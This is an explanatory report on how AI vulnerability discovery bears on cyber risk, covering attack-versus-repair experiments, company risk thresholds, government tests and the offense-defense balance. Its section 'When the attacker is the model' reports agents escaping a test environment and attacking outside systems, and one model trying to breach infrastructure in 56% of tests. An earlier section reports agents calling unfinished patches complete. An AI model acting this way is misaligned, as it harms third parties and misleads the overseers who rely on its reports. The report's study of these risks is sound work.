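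The AI systems scored higher at attack in three of the five environments and at repair in the other two. Their average scores across all five were 0.36 for attack and 0.19 for repair. Four of the seven combinations of model and scaffold did better at attack, and three did better at repair. In a separate comparison on 209 published memory flaws, two of three systems succeeded more often at attack. The third did better at repair, but the difference was not statistically significant.

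These scores don't show that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Heldt and colleagues warn that attack and repair have different success criteria, so the gap between the two averages doesn't measure which side has the advantage. They also chose software they knew well, and five environments is a small sample.

The experiment gives better evidence that a patch can look finished when it isn't. In 92 of 524 tests (18%) where the original exploit no longer worked, another exploit did. Some of these tests were of unfinished repairs, and many came from the same sessions, so the failure rate for finished patches could be quite different. Agents also called 12 repairs to the nonpublic flaws complete, but 9 of them did not get full marks. A maintainer who trusted the agent's assessment could publish a patch that draws attention to a flaw without removing it.

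### Two explanations for the same records

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for why attacks had not clearly followed the surge in discoveries. Defenders may have handled the extra findings without slowing down. Alternatively, attackers may not yet have used AI at scale, or may have used it in ways the catalogs don't capture.

The time from report to fix has held steady, and exploitation has not clearly risen at the firms with early access to Mythos Preview. Both findings support the idea that defenders are keeping up. But maintainers have left most bulk reports unfixed, and Verizon's 26% figure suggests that many users were far behind even before the surge. If defenders are keeping up, it is mainly at well-staffed software companies.

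The timing makes it at least as likely that attackers had barely started. The data on CISA's listings end with flaws published in mid-July. Artex came out that month, and GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, came out in August. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, close to the 14% for Mythos Preview. Few attackers therefore had tools this good for most of the period the catalogs cover.

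Some attackers have since used AI agents. Lbath and colleagues cite a September report by Gambit Security that agents broke into hundreds of online retailers for about $25 each. But they found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to such agents, because few records identify the tool used in an attack. The catalogs for late 2026 will cover a period when capable tools were widely available. But they may miss the most skilled attackers for some time, because they can't list a zero-day that nobody has noticed.

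## How cyber-risk assessments use evidence of vulnerability discovery

When an AI company decides whether to release a model, there are no records of attacks that used it, so the company relies mostly on tests of which vulnerabilities the model can find and exploit. Estimating harm from those tests takes several more steps.

### The parts of an estimate

A simple estimate of cyber risk multiplies four quantities:

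expected harm per year = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance that an attack succeeds × harm from a successful attack

The numbers depend on the kind of attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, advises companies to write detailed scenarios that name the attacker, the flaws and techniques used, the stages of the attack and its likely impact. Companies can then ask at which stage AI would help most.

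Finding a vulnerability mainly raises an attack's chance of success, because an attack through an unpatched flaw is harder to stop. Cheap discovery could also increase the number of attackers and how often they attack. It has little effect on the harm from a successful attack, which depends on what the victim has to lose.

Finding a flaw raises an attacker's chance of success only if the attacker also has an exploit, as Epoch AI points out, and the victim is running the unpatched software. If the software's maker finds the flaw first and users install the patch, the chance of success falls. A model that finds a thousand flaws could therefore raise or lower the total risk, depending on who uses it.

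### OpenAI's thresholds and GPT-6 Astra

Large AI companies set capability thresholds instead of publishing a figure for expected harm. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company deploys a model that reaches the High threshold only after sufficiently reducing the associated risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

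A model can reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in either of two ways. One is to find zero-days of every severity in many hardened systems that people depend on, and to build working exploits for them, with no human helping. The other is to devise new attack strategies and carry them out from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a broad goal. Hardened software has extra protections that make flaws difficult to exploit.

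*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, called the framework's High threshold for cybersecurity vague and its Critical threshold extremely high. Models approached both thresholds quickly. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High. It cited its models' scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The scores had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

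On August 7, 2026, after a few days of tests on the model that became GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By September 1, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, gives three kinds of evidence.

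Astra's perfect score on the ExploitBench benchmark is weak evidence because OpenAI suspects the model remembered some of the old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw in the same software, and used that one instead. OpenAI rebuilt the benchmark with newer flaws, and Astra found and used two zero-days on that version. OpenAI also dropped the capture-the-flag exercises it had used to assess the High level, because models had saturated them.

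OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on widely used, hardened software. They supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. Astra could run up to 64 subordinate agents and search the web. It built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours, but the experts found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Within 12 hours of work on an operating system, Astra found several new flaws and used one to gain more control of the machine than its account allowed.

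In independent tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the company's FrontierCyber suite (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

These results are much better evidence of risk than a benchmark score, because they include new flaws in real, current software. But they don't obviously show that Astra can break into "many" hardened systems. OpenAI describes one successful attack on a browser and one on an operating system. It withheld the products' names and detailed configurations to protect users, so outsiders can't judge how well defended the products were. OpenAI and Irregular may also mean different things by "hardened". The Critical rating seems a reasonable precaution, especially since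 OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what the model could do. However, the rating depends on expert judgment as well as measurements.

### When the attacker is the model

OpenAI also considers attacks that no person ordered. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which a model turns known flaws into exploits, used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment. According to Lbath and colleagues, the agents then attacked several systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved.

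OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a follow-up experiment using ExploitGym's hardest tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but a model may behave differently outside a test.

The incident shows that an estimate based only on human attackers is incomplete. One case isn't enough to estimate how often such incidents happen, but OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also began monitoring many more of its agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

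### Google's and Anthropic's policies

Google's threshold is closer to an estimate of harm. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Google measures this help against a world without generative AI. Google doesn't specify an amount of money or number of victims that would count as severe.

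To decide whether a model is near the threshold, Google tests specific threat scenarios in "early warning evaluations" and may consult outside experts. If the model reaches the threshold, Google then assesses the risk that remains after it adds safeguards. It may consider how many people will have access, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and whether equally capable models with weaker safeguards are already available. Google acknowledges that these assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

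The last of these factors changes what a model is compared with. A model could help attackers far more than having no AI would, yet add little risk if they can already download something just as good. This comparison is a sensible way to judge one release, but if every company uses it, each can find that its own model adds little risk while the total keeps growing.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses this problem by committing the company to acknowledge when its models pose a large absolute risk, even if it contributes little compared with other developers. But the version that took effect on July 8 has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its four thresholds cover two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and the automation of research. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, which may cover cyberattacks but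 doesn't have to.

Anthropic has restricted its models because of their cyber abilities. In June, it wrote that Mythos-class models had reached a threshold where they posed significant risks. It released the next such model in two forms. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use, as having safeguards that block risky cybersecurity work, and Claude Mythos 5 as the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted for a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's policy has no published cyber threshold that outsiders could use to check this decision.

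The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) noted that every Forum member's framework named advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and that thresholds for them can be hard to set and evaluate. Lbath and colleagues write that the companies assess their thresholds mostly through their own tests. An outside assessment can provide a check, though it may use the same benchmarks.

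### Government tests

The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises that no model could solve a year earlier. Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to Mosk. The institute also tested it on a simulated corporate network, where an attack takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

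This test covers much more of an attack than finding a flaw, so it is more directly relevant to the chance of success. But nobody was defending the network. A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. If all the steps were equally difficult, a 30% chance of completing 32 of them would require a success rate of about 96% on each:

0.963³² ≈ 0.30

0.90³² ≈ 0.03

If defenders reduced the success rate per step to 90%, the chance of completing the whole attack would fall from 30% to 3%. The 90% is only an illustration, since real steps differ in difficulty and an attacker can often retry. Still, a small improvement in defense at every step can have a large effect on a long attack, and a test without defenders can't measure that effect.

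The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used ExploitBench to compare models from several countries, and Mythos Preview scored well above the others. ExploitBench keeps the software's normal defenses on, but it gives the model old, known flaws. The scores therefore measure how well a model could attack someone who had not installed a patch, and give little indication of how many new flaws it would find.

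### From benchmark scores to expected harm

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, has tried to estimate all four parts of the calculation. In December 2025, it published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how an AI system with a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the harm they cause. Some of the estimates came from human experts and others from language models playing the part of experts. SaferAI then ran many simulations with values drawn from the estimated ranges to produce a range of possible harm.

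This makes the assumptions visible, so someone who thinks the experts overestimated the number of attackers can adjust that figure and see how much the result changes. However, estimating the number of attackers from a benchmark score is a matter of judgment, and running thousands of simulations doesn't make that judgment more accurate.

The benchmarks also go out of date. SaferAI used two, including Cybench, a set of 40 competition tasks that Mythos Preview essentially saturated, according to Epoch AI. A risk estimate based on Cybench scores would therefore hardly distinguish Mythos Preview from a much stronger successor.

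The assessments differ in how much they depend on tests, real discoveries and judgment:

| Assessment | Main evidence | How it treats the state of the software |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Benchmarks, new zero-days, expert judgment | The threshold requires hardened targets, but OpenAI withholds their details |
| Google, cyber threshold | Tests of threat scenarios, expert judgment | Not part of the threshold's definition |
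| Anthropic, scaling policy | No cyber threshold | Not applicable |
| UK AI Security Institute | Exercises and simulated networks | Networks have no active defenders |
| CAISI | ExploitBench | Old flaws, with normal defenses on |
| SaferAI | Expert estimates based on benchmarks | Depends on the experts' assumptions about the target |

None of these assessments reports how thoroughly people had already searched the software under attack. Without that information, a count of discoveries is hard to apply to a different target.

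### Neglected code and hardened targets

A flaw in neglected code can do as much harm as one in a well-known operating system. An attacker who finds a flaw in a hospital's unaudited software doesn't need a model that can defeat the newest browser. When a model finds flaws in such code, that is direct evidence of a present risk to the people who use it.

Vulnerability discoveries are much weaker evidence about well-defended software. The first Mythos Preview scan of curl, which other AI tools had already searched, found only one minor vulnerability. The gap in Irregular's results also suggests that a model can find serious flaws in real products and still fail against the best-protected ones. An assessment that added up all of a model's discoveries would not show this difference.

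A poor result from testing a model alone can also lead assessors to underestimate the risk. Schneier and David Lie expected Mythos to do worst on software unlike its training data, but they warned that an attacker who knew such a system well could supply the missing expertise and use the model's reasoning to search it. They wanted Anthropic to give more specialists in such software access to the model, so that defenders could combine it with the same kind of knowledge.

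Schneier and Lie also objected that Anthropic had shown the public only successes. Outside security contractors had agreed with 89% of 198 severity ratings by the model, but Anthropic had not released the rate of false alarms in its unfiltered output. That rate matters for a risk estimate because attackers also lose time to false alarms. If a model reports a hundred flaws and only one is real, an attacker needs the skill to pick it out. Anthropic has since published confirmation rates, but only for the findings that reviewers checked.

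Old discoveries are also a poor guide to what the next model will find. Once maintainers fix the easy flaws, a model of the same strength should find less in the same code, but a stronger one may find flaws that its predecessor could not. In a private OpenAI test called Sandbox Bench, models attack 22 pieces of software similar to those OpenAI uses internally. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded against one and Astra against ten. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. A forecast for Astra based on Sol's result would have been far too low, even though that result was accurate for Sol.

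### How long restricted access keeps a capability scarce

Estimates of how many people could carry out an attack also depend on who has access to the model. Anthropic and OpenAI limit access to their models' strongest cyber capabilities, but a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Such limits can therefore keep a capability scarce only until about the time open-weight models catch up, and they may fail sooner if people steal a restricted model or get around its safeguards.

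Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the leading ones by about 8 months on a group of twelve benchmarks, while other estimates range from 4 to 7 months. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the delay for AI in general has often been less than a year.

One open-weight model caught up sooner at building exploits. GLM-5.3, released about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, built working exploits in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. But this result comes from one kind of test. CAISI had found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so open-weight models may catch up on some tasks well before others.

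Large companies can take more than six months to get a patch onto most of their machines, so even the longer estimate, a head start of eight months, would be just enough for a software maker that found and fixed a flaw immediately. If the head start were four months, many users would still be exposed when attackers got a comparable model.

Whether the gap will close depends partly on how one measures it. Fogelson and colleagues compare a leading developer, whose effective computing power grows by a factor of b each year, with a cheaper one whose power grows by a smaller factor, a. Effective computing power includes improvements in hardware and training methods. If both start with C and a model's performance is P, the gap after t years is:

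gap = P(bᵗ × C) − P(aᵗ × C)

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so if both models' scores keep rising with computing power, they approach the same limit and the gap between them shrinks toward zero. If performance has no limit and grows in proportion to the logarithm of computing power, the gap is proportional to t × log(b ÷ a), which increases every year.

Both cases could apply to cyberattacks. Exploiting a known flaw on an unpatched machine takes a certain level of skill, which a cheap model will probably reach eventually. But an attacker looking for a flaw that the defenders' models have missed is competing with those defenders, so a lead in ability could remain valuable even after every model scores 100% on the benchmark. The 4-to-8-month delay is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long a particular level of ability stays scarce, but it doesn't show that all attackers will soon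 match the best-equipped defenders.

### Whether defenders or attackers gain

People who expect defenders to gain point out that software makers can search their own code first and fix what they find for everyone. Many defenders can also search at the same time, and Epoch AI notes that vulnerability discovery is well suited to such parallel work. Some company policies rely on similar reasoning. Google recommends less protection against theft for a model that reaches its cyber threshold than for one that speeds up AI research, partly because it expects automated defense to limit the damage. Anthropic lets every user of Claude Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks other cyber work it considers risky.

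The other side emphasizes the danger of responding too late. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while defenders have to fix many and get the patches installed. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of the Mythos models became widely available, developers would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. According to Mosk, the governor of the Bank of England said that Anthropic's model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

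The two sides often cite discoveries that fit both views. If Google fixed a thousand flaws, the benefit would be large if attackers were about to find them, but small if nobody else would have found them for decades. Mosk argues that finding a flaw is valuable only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it. Similarly, an exploit built in a laboratory shows what an attacker could do, but not that attackers will gain more than defenders.

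The most convincing evidence that vulnerability discovery helps defenders would be a fall in zero-day attacks on software they had searched, compared with similar software they had not. Zero-days are especially important because even after someone detects an attack, the flaw stays unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34, according to research that Mosk cites. At the firms with early access to Mythos Preview, the share of published flaws that were already under attack fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms. This is at most a hint that the firms with early access got ahead of attackers, because publishing more flaws lowers the share even if the number under attack stays the same.

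The clearest evidence that AI favors attackers would be an increase in successful break-ins through newly found or newly patched flaws, especially after comparable open-weight models appeared. The data on exploited flaws mostly predate those models, and the attacks that British officials reported in the fall used known weaknesses. Those attacks suggest that AI helps attackers exploit slow patching, but they don't show that attackers are finding new flaws before defenders do.

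The answer may also differ between victims. The makers of major browsers and operating systems had the model first and have staff to fix what it finds. A regional bank with unusual software may have neither early access nor the staff. Mosk's data also can't show whether users installed the fixes. During the months of restricted access, discovery probably helped the large software makers more than it helped attackers. The evidence is too limited to extend that conclusion to everyone who depends on software, or to the period since August.
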